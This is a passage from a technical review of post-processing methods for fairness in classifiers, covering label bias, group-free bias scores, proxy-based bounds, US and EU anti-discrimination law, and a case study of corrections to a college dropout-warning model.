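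Comparisons can also mislead when methods optimise different objectives. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a threshold correction reduced accuracy in the worst-off intersectional group by 13.3 percentage points on average, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2. The software set the correction's thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, while the other methods used their default thresholds. Much of the apparent loss therefore reflected a different balance between false positives and false negatives.

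Large networks for images and text often make no mistakes on their training data. Every group then has the same training error rates, so a constraint applied during training has no effect, and gaps between groups reappear on new people. *OxonFair* (2024), which introduces a fairness toolkit, recommends choosing thresholds on held-out data for this reason. It also shows that decision trees, random forests and boosted trees with default settings reached zero training error on standard tabular datasets, which made the reductions method fail.

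Combining constrained training with post-processing seems to add little. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models under a constraint until the fairness gap fell below a set level, then used post-processing to correct the remaining gap. On exam and income data, the results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

The choice of correction also matters. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic records generated with differential privacy and found that post-processing gave the best trade-offs overall. Among the post-processing methods, relabelling people near the threshold worked most consistently, equalized-odds correction was also reliable, and withholding scores to preserve calibration had the most variable results.

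### Corrections that lower a loss

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration corrections lower a loss at every step, so they do not inherently reduce accuracy as parity constraints do. Each step of the basic multicalibration algorithm corrects a set of people who share a score and therefore a decision. If the algorithm knows the set's true rate exactly, the new score leads to whichever of the two decisions is more accurate for the set as a whole, so accuracy cannot fall.

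Multiaccuracy offers less protection against lost accuracy. A lower loss makes better decisions likely but does not guarantee them. Suppose half of a subgroup scores 0.45 and the other half 0.20, while the true rates are 0.45 and 0.40. The average score is 0.1 too low. Adding 0.1 to every score halves the mean squared distance from the true rates, from 0.02 to 0.01, but it also moves the first half above a threshold of 0.5, so accuracy in the subgroup falls from 57.5% to 52.5%.

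Removing errors can also reduce the accuracy lost to parity constraints. In the running example, correcting the recent immigrants' scores cuts the accuracy lost to equalized odds from 6.8 percentage points to 3.4, so an error in the scores caused about half of the original loss.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with the recorded outcomes. If these are biased against one group, a fairer rule may appear less accurate when it is actually more accurate. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) analysed when imposing a fairness constraint recovers the more accurate rule.

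Suppose group B is a quarter of the population and group A is the rest. In each group, the best possible rule accepts half the people and is correct for 90% of those it accepts and 90% of those it rejects. Group A's records are correct, but half of group B's positives are recorded as negatives. Only 45% of the people in B whom the best rule accepts then have a positive record, so a model trained to match the records rejects everyone in B.

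| Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 86.3% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | 85.0% | 90% |

On the records, equal opportunity appears to cost 1.3 percentage points. In truth, it gains ten.

Equal opportunity works here because the mislabelling is random among group B's positives, so those who keep a positive record are a representative sample. The best rule accepts 90% of them, as it does in group A. Rejecting everyone in B would satisfy the constraint only if the rule also rejected everyone with a positive record in A, which would cause far too many errors in the larger group.

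Equalized odds fails in this case because it excludes the best rule. Many of group B's recorded negatives are really positives, so that rule appears to have a false positive rate of 37% in B and 10% in A. Demographic parity would succeed, because wrong labels do not change how many people the best rule accepts, although Blum and Stangl list it as inadequate for this kind of bias. Demographic parity fails when positives from group B are missing from the data. If half of them are missing and the best rule makes no mistakes, that rule appears to accept a third of group B and half of group A.

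#### The general conditions

Let r be group B's share of the population and q the share of people about whom the best rule is wrong. In group B, the data include a share β₊ of the positives and a share β₋ of the negatives, and a share ν of the included positives are mislabelled. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2q) + r[(1 − q)β₊(1 − 2ν) − qβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2q) + r[(1 − q)β₋ − qβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

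The first condition means that the best rule fits the biased data better than rejecting everybody, and the second means that it fits better than accepting everybody. The first term in each condition comes from group A's correct records, so the method works best when group B is small. If B is at most a quarter of the population and q is below a third, both conditions hold however severe the bias is.

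*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It also allows the error rate q to vary from person to person, up to a limit.

Their proof connects the result to post-processing by showing that this kind of bias lowers or raises the scores in group B without changing their order. In the example, the bias halves group B's scores from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.45 and 0.05, and a lower threshold for B recovers the best rule. If the base model returned only decisions, it would reject everyone in B, and no correction could then tell them apart, as in Woodworth and colleagues' construction.

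#### Whether the assumptions hold

Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, bias that does not depend on a person's features, and equal true base rates in both groups. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) repeated their setting with samples of 300 to 30,000 people. In that setting, correcting a finished model and training under the constraint gave similar results. When the true base rates differed, the results diverged, because the training method could trade some fairness for accuracy and the tested correction could not.

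The assumption about base rates is the hardest to check. In the example, half of group A and a quarter of group B have positive records. Group B's true base rate could also be 25%, in which case equal opportunity would reduce true accuracy. To find out whether its records reflect the true base rates, an institution needs outside evidence, such as surveys showing that two groups commit an offence equally often although police arrest one of them more.

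*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) introduced mislabelling and missing records separately into several datasets and found that mislabelling increased unfairness considerably more, with an especially large effect on the disadvantaged group's true positive rate.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) bases part of its benchmark on a dataset that allows a direct test of whether a constraint improves true accuracy. The dataset contains people's guesses about how 856 pupils would do at school, along with the pupils' actual results. Developers can train and correct a model on the guesses, then measure its accuracy on the results. Even the results may contain some bias, and Defrance and colleagues note that such datasets are rare and often small.

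## Corrections without group labels, and what the law allows

Most parity corrections require group labels, which an institution may lack or may not be allowed to use. An institution can use these labels to fit a correction to past cases, apply it to a new person, or check the result, and methods differ in which of these uses they need.

| Method | To fit the correction | To apply it to a person | To check the result |
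|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds, moving score distributions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FairProjection | Yes | Yes, or an estimate | Yes |
| Bias scores | Yes | An estimate | Yes |
| Multicalibration for named groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiaccuracy with an auditor that sees only ordinary features | No | No | Yes |
| Multiaccuracy or multicalibration over proxies | Only in a separate sample, without outcomes | An estimate | No, if an upper bound is enough |

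The last column is the hardest to avoid. Kim and colleagues ran their auditor without skin-colour labels, but needed them on the test images to check the result. Labels used for checking can come from a small sample of volunteers and need not be used in decisions.

### Reversing decisions without knowing the group

When group membership is unknown, a second model can estimate it from a person's other features. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, use such estimates to choose which of the base model's decisions to reverse.

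As in Menon and Williamson's rule, g(x) is the probability that a person belongs to group A, and k is the group's share of the population. Reversing a decision costs |2f(x) − 1| in expected accuracy. For demographic parity, the bias score divides the effect on the gap by this cost:

s(x) = ± [g(x)/k − (1 − g(x))/(1 − k)] / |2f(x) − 1|,

with a plus sign for people the model accepts and a minus sign for those it rejects. If group A has the higher acceptance rate, the best rule reverses every decision with s(x) > t, where a lower t closes more of the gap.

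Suppose the groups are the same size and t = 3. An accepted applicant with a 60% chance of repaying and a 75% chance of belonging to group A has a bias score of 1 / 0.2 = 5, which is above t, so the lender now rejects them. If their chance of repaying were 80%, their score would be 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 and the lender would still accept them. The lender would also still accept an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying and a 55% chance of belonging to group A, whose score is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.

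For demographic parity, this is Menon and Williamson's rule in another form. Chen and colleagues extend it to equalized odds and to several group attributes at once. Each constraint k has its own bias score, and the rule reverses a decision when

Σ_k z_k s_k(x) > 1,

where the weights z_k depend on the permitted gaps. Equalized odds needs two bias scores, one for each true outcome, and a model that predicts outcome and group together. In a simulation, tightening the permitted gap from 15% to 1% restored some decisions that the looser rule had reversed. Under equalized odds, then, no single ranking shows whose decision is most biased.

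The rule needs no lottery if bias scores vary continuously, but it makes errors. A quarter of the people who resemble the first applicant belong to group B, and the rule denies them loans even though it is meant to close a gap that disadvantages group B.

#### How accurate the group estimate must be

Chen and colleagues choose t on a validation set with known outcomes and groups. The gap on new people then exceeds the permitted level by at most order √(log N / N), where N is the size of that set. Errors in the estimated probabilities reduce accuracy but do not weaken this guarantee, because the validation set has real group labels.

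Other methods depend more heavily on the group estimate. Xian and colleagues explain that their private regression method could work without group labels at decision time, but it would need more data, and its fairness would depend on how accurately a second model predicts groups. According to *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), errors in the predicted outcomes also reduce accuracy more when the permitted gap is small.

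A closed vendor model also makes correction harder. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) applied bias scores to a vendor-controlled system that warns schools about struggling students, trying 100 thresholds between −5 and 5. If a school sees only the vendor's score, it can estimate group membership only from that score. Two students with the same score then always get the same decision, so the correction can only move the cut-offs for everyone.

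#### Results on faces and court records

Chen and colleagues tested their method on the CelebA photographs, predicting whether annotators had given a face a certain label. The table shows accuracy, then the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The bias scores had a target gap of 1%.

| Label and groups | No correction | Bias scores | Hardt and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
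| "Big nose", by sex | 84.1%, gap 44.9 | 83.2%, gap 1.7 | 78.2%, gap 0.5 |
| "Attractive", by sex | 81.9%, gap 23.8 | 79.3%, gap 4.0 | 71.7%, gap 3.8 |
| "Attractive", by age | 82.0%, gap 24.7 | 76.9%, gap 2.0 | 71.4%, gap 3.4 |
| "Bags under eyes", by sex | 85.2%, gap 19.0 | 83.1%, gap 1.7 | 80.2%, gap 1.7 |

The method without group labels was more accurate than the one with them, which is odd. Knowing the group cannot reduce accuracy when scores are Bayes-optimal, so the difference probably comes from the base scores or from how the comparison applied Hardt and colleagues' method. Photographs are also a favourable test for the method without labels, because a network can usually infer a person's sex from them.

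On COMPAS, with 3,166 training records and 1,056 validation records, the corrected gaps were often well above the target, and a post-processing method that used the true groups did better on demographic parity. On the Adult census data, the gaps were at or near their targets, and accuracy was higher than with a method that imposed the constraint during training.

*Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a projection that aligns two groups' feature distributions without using anyone's group label to compute or apply the projection.

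### What a proxy can hide

A proxy is an estimate of group membership used in place of the real label. Suppose the lender in the running example uses a proxy that misclassifies 10% of each group. The true acceptance rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured rates are 47% and 23%, a gap of 24 points instead of 30. The lender can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.8, which is one minus twice the error rate.

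This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. If the 100 misplaced people from group A were all accepted and the 100 from group B all rejected, the measured gap would be ten points, and in the opposite case it would be 50. We can therefore infer little about the true gap from the error rate alone. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that proxies usually cannot determine parity violations exactly.

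#### An upper bound for subgroup errors

Bharti and colleagues instead calculate how large a violation of multiaccuracy or multicalibration could be. They need one sample with features and outcomes, and another with features and groups. The second sample trains the proxy and gives its error rate e, the share of the whole population that it misclassifies. For multiaccuracy,

true violation ≤ violation measured with the proxy + min(e, √(e × MSE)),

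where MSE is the model's mean squared error. The same extra term works for multicalibration, with violations measured as calibration error.

For multiaccuracy, the extra term arises because the true and measured violations can differ only through people whom the proxy misclassifies. Each of them contributes a residual of at most 1 in absolute value, so the two violations differ by at most e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the second limit, √(e × MSE), which is smaller when the model's error in predicting outcomes (MSE) is below the proxy's error in predicting groups (e).

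The lender's 100 recent immigrants score 0.2 although 60% would repay, a true violation of 0.02. Suppose a proxy finds a representative 80 of them and wrongly includes 20 low scorers from group A, of whom 20% would repay. It misclassifies 40 of 2,000 people, an error rate of 2%. Of the 100 people it selects, 52 would repay, so the measured violation is 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016. This is a fifth lower than the true violation, but adding the error rate gives an upper bound of 0.016 + 0.02 = 0.036, which is above the true value.

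#### Why correcting over the proxy helps

A lender without group labels cannot reduce the proxy's error rate, but it can use multiaccuracy and multicalibration corrections to reduce the other two quantities in the bound, the measured violation and the mean squared error. Bharti and colleagues prove that the worst bound over all the groups cannot rise if the mean squared error does not rise and the largest measured violation after the correction is below the smallest one before it.

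| Lending example | Before | After raising the selected people's scores to 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured violation | 0.016 | 0 |
| Upper bound | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| True violation | 0.020 | 0.0072 |
| Average error for immigrants | 40 points | 14.4 points |

The benefit is uneven. The 20 immigrants whom the proxy missed still score 0.2, while the 20 people it wrongly included now have scores 32 points too high. The theorem also concerns only the bound, so it doesn't guarantee that the correction improves immigrants' scores. If the original scores had been right for immigrants and wrong only for the other people the proxy selected, the correction would have made the immigrants' scores worse.

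For small groups, the bound can be too loose to be useful. A value of 0.020 for a group that makes up 5% of applicants allows an average error of 40 points, as large as the original error. A proxy that put no one in the group would have an error rate equal to the group's share of the population, so a low error rate is reassuring only if it is much lower than that share.

#### Results with missing race and sex

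Bharti and colleagues tested the method on census records from California and on 127,118 chest X-rays, hiding race, sex or both. The base model in the table is a decision tree.

| Task | Hidden information | Examples of proxy error | Bound on calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | Black women 2.7%, white women 12.2% | 0.21 → 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | Black women 0.5%, women 7.9% | 0.25 → 0.09 |
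| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | Black women 2.0%, white patients 9.2% | 0.42 → 0.13 |

On the insurance task, a record of giving birth in the past year helped reveal sex. The X-ray proxies estimated race and sex from the images themselves.

Better base models needed less correction. On the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network trained directly on the images started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12. Their measured violations were about 0.03, so most of each bound came from the proxies' errors. Correction therefore made almost no difference. Bharti and colleagues warn that proxies can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination, and recommend using them only to assess and promote fairness.

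### Employment law in the United States

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added section 703(l) to Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. The section forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. These prohibited adjustments are unusually close to the mathematical operations used in post-processing.

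Congress was responding to race norming, in which public employment agencies reported each applicant's percentile rank within their racial group. Chzhen and colleagues' method begins with the same step. The ban's wording also fits group thresholds almost exactly, so an employer that applied them to a test score would break the law even if the thresholds made hiring more accurate.

Lawyers disagree about whether the output of a hiring model is a test result. Some read the ban as covering only examinations, which would exclude a model that ranks CVs. Others think it covers any score used to select candidates, since the section was meant to stop employers from changing results by group. Supporters of group-aware corrections can also cite Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 that allowed some voluntary affirmative action, but neither concerned altered test scores.

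A multiaccuracy correction that uses only ordinary features has a stronger defence, because two candidates with the same features get the same adjustment whatever their race. Timing may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in who passed. But it accepted that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to all races. An employer could argue that fitting a correction before anyone applies is part of designing the test. An opponent could reply that a correction adopted because of its racial effects alters results on the basis of race, even if race is not an input to the formula.

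Multicalibration for named racial groups is harder to defend. It makes scores more accurate, but it can give two candidates with identical features different scores because of their race.

### Lending law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, sex, national origin and several other characteristics. Treating applicants differently because of such a characteristic is disparate treatment, so separate thresholds by race are unlawful in ordinary lending. Disparate impact, by contrast, occurs when a neutral policy harms one group disproportionately, whatever the lender intended.

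For almost 50 years, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised disparate impact through an "effects test". A lender could be liable for a neutral practice with unequal effects unless the practice met a legitimate business need and no less unequal alternative could reasonably meet it. This gave lenders a reason to look for fairer models, but it did not allow them to set thresholds by race.

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a matching change to Regulation B that November and issued the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the following April. The rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, provides that the effects test does not apply under ECOA.

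The CFPB argues that ECOA, unlike some other civil rights laws, has no language about effects, and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact. The agency worried in its proposal, quoted in Law360's *What CFPB Disparate Impact Proposal Means For Lenders* (2025), that lenders would adjust policies to achieve particular outcomes for protected groups. The National Consumer Law Center disagrees in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It notes that ECOA uses the phrase "on the basis of", which the Supreme Court has read to include disparate impact in employment law, and that Congress repeatedly amended ECOA without rejecting the effects test.

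Fair housing groups sued on 27 May 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), lists BLDS and SolasAI among the plaintiffs. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the plaintiffs' services include helping lenders detect and reduce bias in credit models. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will run into January 2027, so the rule applies in the meantime.

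Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. NCLC also lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination. In employment, Title VII itself provides for disparate-impact claims, and an executive order cannot repeal it.

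#### Why estimated groups are not a safe alternative

The new official commentary on Regulation B still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies, if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Bias scores for race appear to fit this description because they estimate each applicant's race in order to change decisions in favour of one racial group, and not knowing the applicant's actual race is no obvious defence for the lender.

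A correction that raises scores for people with short credit histories, because their records show that they repay more often than predicted, is easier to defend. It is based on repayment records and would apply to anyone with the same credit history. The legal risk grows if the lender chose that subgroup because of its members' national origin. Supporters would say the lender was only fixing an error, but critics could say it had used credit history as a proxy for national origin.

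The CFPB also narrowed an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. According to the CFPB's summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*, these programmes can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a shared characteristic of participants. NCLC says the change applies to for-profit lenders, which lose what had been their clearest route to race-conscious lending.

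Even checking for bias can be difficult, because Regulation B limits what lenders may ask about race and sex. It makes exceptions for some monitoring and self-testing, but many lenders outside the mortgage market have to rely on proxies.

### Data protection and equality law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The conditions remain strict:

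- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse, controls access and uses safeguards such as pseudonymisation.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The same regulation postponed the AI Act's main obligations for credit scoring, hiring and other high-risk uses listed in Annex III, moving them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The permission to process sensitive data already applies, so that providers can prepare.

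Article 4a suits methods that need sensitive data only to fit or check a correction. A lender could audit its scores by ethnicity, correct them using ordinary features, and delete the ethnicity data. With group thresholds, the lender would need every new applicant's ethnicity, which is hard to reconcile with deletion. Even if the lender argued that each decision corrects bias afresh, it would still have to show that no method using less sensitive data would work.

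Estimating ethnicity may not avoid these limits, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 (case C-184/20) that data protection law also covers information that reveals sensitive characteristics indirectly. Sex and age are not on the list of specially protected data, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

#### Positive action

A law that permits processing data does not necessarily permit treating people differently. EU equality directives forbid direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. They also forbid neutral rules that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless those rules are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. As an exception, member states may allow positive action to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to characteristics such as ethnicity or sex.

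The Court of Justice has kept this exception narrow in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. It allowed a preference for equally qualified women in *Marschall* (1997), where the employer still assessed each candidate individually and could choose a man because of his particular circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that preferred sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified ones.

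Group thresholds in hiring look much like the rule in *Abrahamsson*, since they can automatically select a lower-scoring woman over a higher-scoring man. The argument for them is that scores can mismeasure qualifications. If a model underrates women, a lower threshold for them may select the better-qualified candidates, and the employer is then correcting a measurement rather than granting a preference. This argument requires evidence that the scores are wrong. It does not apply to an employer whose scores are calibrated for both sexes and who only wants equal selection rates.

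Accuracy is not always a defence either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the court struck down an exemption that let insurers use actuarial data to set different premiums for men and women. An insurer that calibrated its prices separately for men and women would face the same prohibition, however well the prices matched the risks. A multiaccuracy correction based on driving records would not use sex directly, but the insurer would still have to justify it if it disadvantaged one sex.

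## Which groups gain and lose when outputs are adjusted

A correction can be lawful and meet its target yet make things worse for the people it was meant to help. To detect this, an institution has to check which people received different decisions and whether they gained or lost as a result.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

Many colleges buy early warning systems that predict which new students will drop out, so that advisers can contact them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey and colleagues studied 168,550 first-semester student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica on half the records and calibrated it on a quarter. They then treated the replica as a black box, applied six corrections to its outputs, and measured the results on the remaining 42,138 students.

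A positive prediction here means that the student is expected to succeed, so advisers do not contact them. A false positive is a struggling student who gets no help. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded anyway but takes up some of the advisers' limited time. The table shows the results for domestic and international students.

| Correction | Predictions changed | Predicted to succeed, domestic / international | Gap in points | Struggling students missed, domestic / international |
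|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.6% / 91.6% | 16.0 | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| One tuned threshold for everyone | 942 | 79.4% / 91.6% | 12.2 | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| Separate logistic curve for each group | 0 | 75.6% / 91.6% | 16.0 | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Bias scores | 76 | 75.6% / 91.2% | 15.6 | 43.8% / 55.1% |
| Relabelling near the threshold | 1,141 | 71.3% / 92.1% | 20.8 | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| Stand-in model | 706 | 75.6% / 95.6% | 20.0 | 43.8% / 77.3% |
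| Equal positive rates | 15,485 | 47.0% / 43.6% | 3.4, reversed | 16.4% / 8.7% |

The tuned threshold narrowed the gap only by predicting success for more domestic students, so advisers would miss more struggling domestic students. Relabelling and the stand-in model were meant to close the gap but widened it.

#### Who counts as disadvantaged

Relabelling gives students near the threshold the favourable prediction if they are in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one otherwise. The implementation treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. There were fewer international students than domestic ones, so borderline international students got the favourable prediction, even though the model already predicted success for a larger share of international students.

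The stand-in model made the same assumption. It estimates how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and corrects predictions that seem to depend on group membership. All 706 changed predictions were for international students. The published rates imply that about 580 of these students were struggling and would now get no help.

McConvey and colleagues then reran both corrections, this time treating the group with the lowest positive rate as disadvantaged. Relabelling now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points. The stand-in model changed nothing, because other parts of its procedure also relied on the disadvantaged group being a minority.

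The published rates also give approximate numbers of students for the two versions of relabelling:

| | No correction | Smallest group disadvantaged | Lowest positive rate disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive rates | 16.0 points | 20.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Struggling domestic students missed | 3,650 | 3,200 | 4,150 |
| Struggling international students missed | 1,550 | 1,600 | 1,250 |
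| Successful students flagged | 1,550 | 2,150 | 1,500 |
| All students flagged | 7,450 | 8,400 | 7,150 |

The version that narrowed the gap missed the largest number of struggling students, about 5,400. The version that widened it missed the fewest, about 4,800, partly because it flagged more students. But the "favourable" prediction also denies help to struggling students, so a group with a low positive rate is not clearly losing out. McConvey and colleagues accept that neither group size nor positive rates can show who is disadvantaged.

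#### Flagging half the students

To equalise positive rates, McConvey and colleagues gave each group its own threshold, set so that about half of its students would be predicted to succeed. This correction flagged 54% of all students. Without it, the replica flagged about 8% to 25% of each group's students, which they consider a realistic load for advisers.

The longer list included 85% of the struggling students, up from 53%, but it also included about 13,450 students who would have succeeded anyway. If advisers could still contact only 7,450 students and chose them at random from this list, they would reach about 3,100 struggling students, compared with about 5,900 using the original list.

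#### Removing a gap by missing more students

The bias scores had their largest effect for gender, reducing the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 3.5 points to 0.3. However, the share of struggling students whom advisers would miss rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men, leaving about 3,400 more students without help.

The correction had to bring the gap in true positive rates below five points, and the gap between women and men already met this limit. The changes probably came from a third category, students of unknown gender, whose true positive rate was 30 points below women's. This category combines non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing records. The test data include 42 of them, of whom 18 succeeded. If so, the correction withdrew help from thousands of students because of a gap measured on so few.

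Three other corrections raised this group's true positive rate from 0.667 to 0.722, or from 12 to 13 of 18 students. Relabelling also missed three more of the group's 24 struggling students. The 95% confidence interval for the higher rate runs from 0.50 to 0.93, so it is unclear whether the corrections helped. There is better evidence that the group started out worse off, since the interval for its original rate, 0.43 to 0.88, lies below the rates for both women and men.

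### Fairness theatre and what carries over

McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for corrections that make the figures on an institution's dashboard look fairer while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. The term does not imply deliberate deception, and it excludes corrections that change almost nothing, because those don't improve the dashboard figures either. Their clearest example is the use of bias scores for gender. The choice of published figures is partly to blame, because a dashboard that also reported the share of struggling students who were missed would have exposed the problem.

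Several of the failures come from how the researchers implemented the methods. Kamiran and colleagues' relabelling method lets the user name the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity does not require a positive rate of 50%, and a rate of 82% for every group would have flagged about as many students as the uncorrected model. Some of the corrections were also simplified. For example, the original separate-classifier method trains a full model for each group, which a college cannot do with a closed system.

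The exact error rates depend on the replica. McConvey and colleagues could not compare its predictions with the vendor's and do not expect the rates to carry over. The outcome is also crude because it counts students who transferred to another college as failures. In addition, the records do not show who had already received help.

Any correction of this type would have other problems. Without new information in the scores, moving a group's threshold reduces one kind of error in that group only by increasing the other. Someone also has to decide which group is disadvantaged and which error harms it, and an institution that sees only a vendor's scores may know too little to decide well.

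### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods reach parity by levelling down, which means making some people worse off and nobody better off. For example, if a screening test finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, a hospital could equalise the rates by ignoring some of the positive results in the first group. More people would then die of cancer, and the second group would gain nothing.

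The lending example contains a case of this kind. It has 500 good borrowers in group A and 320 in group B.

| Rule | Good borrowers accepted, A | Good borrowers accepted, B | Bad borrowers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 400 | 160 | 140 | 80% |
| Equal opportunity, most accurate version | 250 | 160 | 103 | 74.4% |
| Equal opportunity, nobody loses a loan | 400 | 256 | 524 | 65.6% |
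| Equalized odds | 270 | 173 | 160 | 73.2% |
| True positive rate of at least 54% in each group | 400 | 173 | 192 | 78.1% |

Under the most accurate equal-opportunity rule, 150 good borrowers in group A are refused loans and nobody in group B gains one. Under equalized odds, 130 good borrowers in group A lose their loans but 13 in group B gain them, so the result is not pure levelling down.

Levelling down happens here because it closes the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy. Narrowing the gap by one percentage point results in 3.75 fewer correct decisions if the lender refuses high scorers in group A, and 9.6 fewer if it accepts low scorers in group B. An algorithm that maximises accuracy under the constraint will therefore refuse people in group A.

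Raising group B to group A's level is not clearly better. It gives loans to 96 more people in group B who will repay, but also to 384 more who will default. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, treat a loan as a harm to someone who cannot repay it. On that assumption, the change may hurt group B more than it helps. They argue more generally that a fairness measure can stop being a good measure once an algorithm has to satisfy it, because the algorithm may satisfy it without producing the fair distribution that justified the measure.

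#### Evidence from census data and housing advertisements

On American census data, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* found that equalized-odds thresholds reduced accuracy as much in the whole population as in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points in the whole population, more than in that subgroup, so the harm was widespread rather than concentrated in one subgroup. The size of the loss partly reflects the software's settings, but very few of the corrections would have been acceptable in practice. When the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of the uncorrected model's in only 1.7% of cases.

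In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to make the audience of each housing ad resemble the people eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race. Meta's correction adjusts the advertiser's bids when too few people from one group are seeing the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads with and without the correction. The correction reduced the racial imbalance to below 10% in all 18 tests for race, but the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more.

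Imana and colleagues compared the number of people reached in each group by an advertisement for a hair product. With Meta's correction, both groups saw less of it in four of the six comparisons. The tests were small, with a budget of $20 for each advertisement, and the two versions in each pair ran on different audiences. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing the budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, so the loss was avoidable.

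The settlement also shows how a badly chosen measure can hide who benefits. Its measure counts how many times people see an advertisement, not how many people see it. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect parity.

### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints, which set a level that every group must reach but may exceed, such as a true positive rate of 70%. In the last row of the lending table, these constraints treat group B exactly as equalized odds does, but the 130 good borrowers in group A keep their loans, and accuracy is 78.1% instead of 73.2%.

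A higher minimum means more bad loans and lower accuracy. At a minimum true positive rate of 60%, the lender would accept 32 more good borrowers in group B than without a constraint, but also 128 more bad ones, and accuracy would fall to 75.2%. A gap between the groups would remain, which someone who values equality itself will count as a failure.

A minimum alone does not always prevent levelling down. According to the *OxonFair* documentation, a group well above the minimum can fall towards it if that makes the model more accurate. The toolkit therefore has a setting that prevents such falls and can be combined with a parity constraint. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise suggests combining equality between groups with a baseline for each, to protect the better-off group. In the lending example, combining this protection with equal opportunity gives the rule with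 524 bad loans.

Minimum rates can also help when data are scarce. *OxEnsemble* (2025) applies them to several models that vote on each case. If every model finds more than half of a group's positives and their errors are independent, voting can raise the group's rate further.

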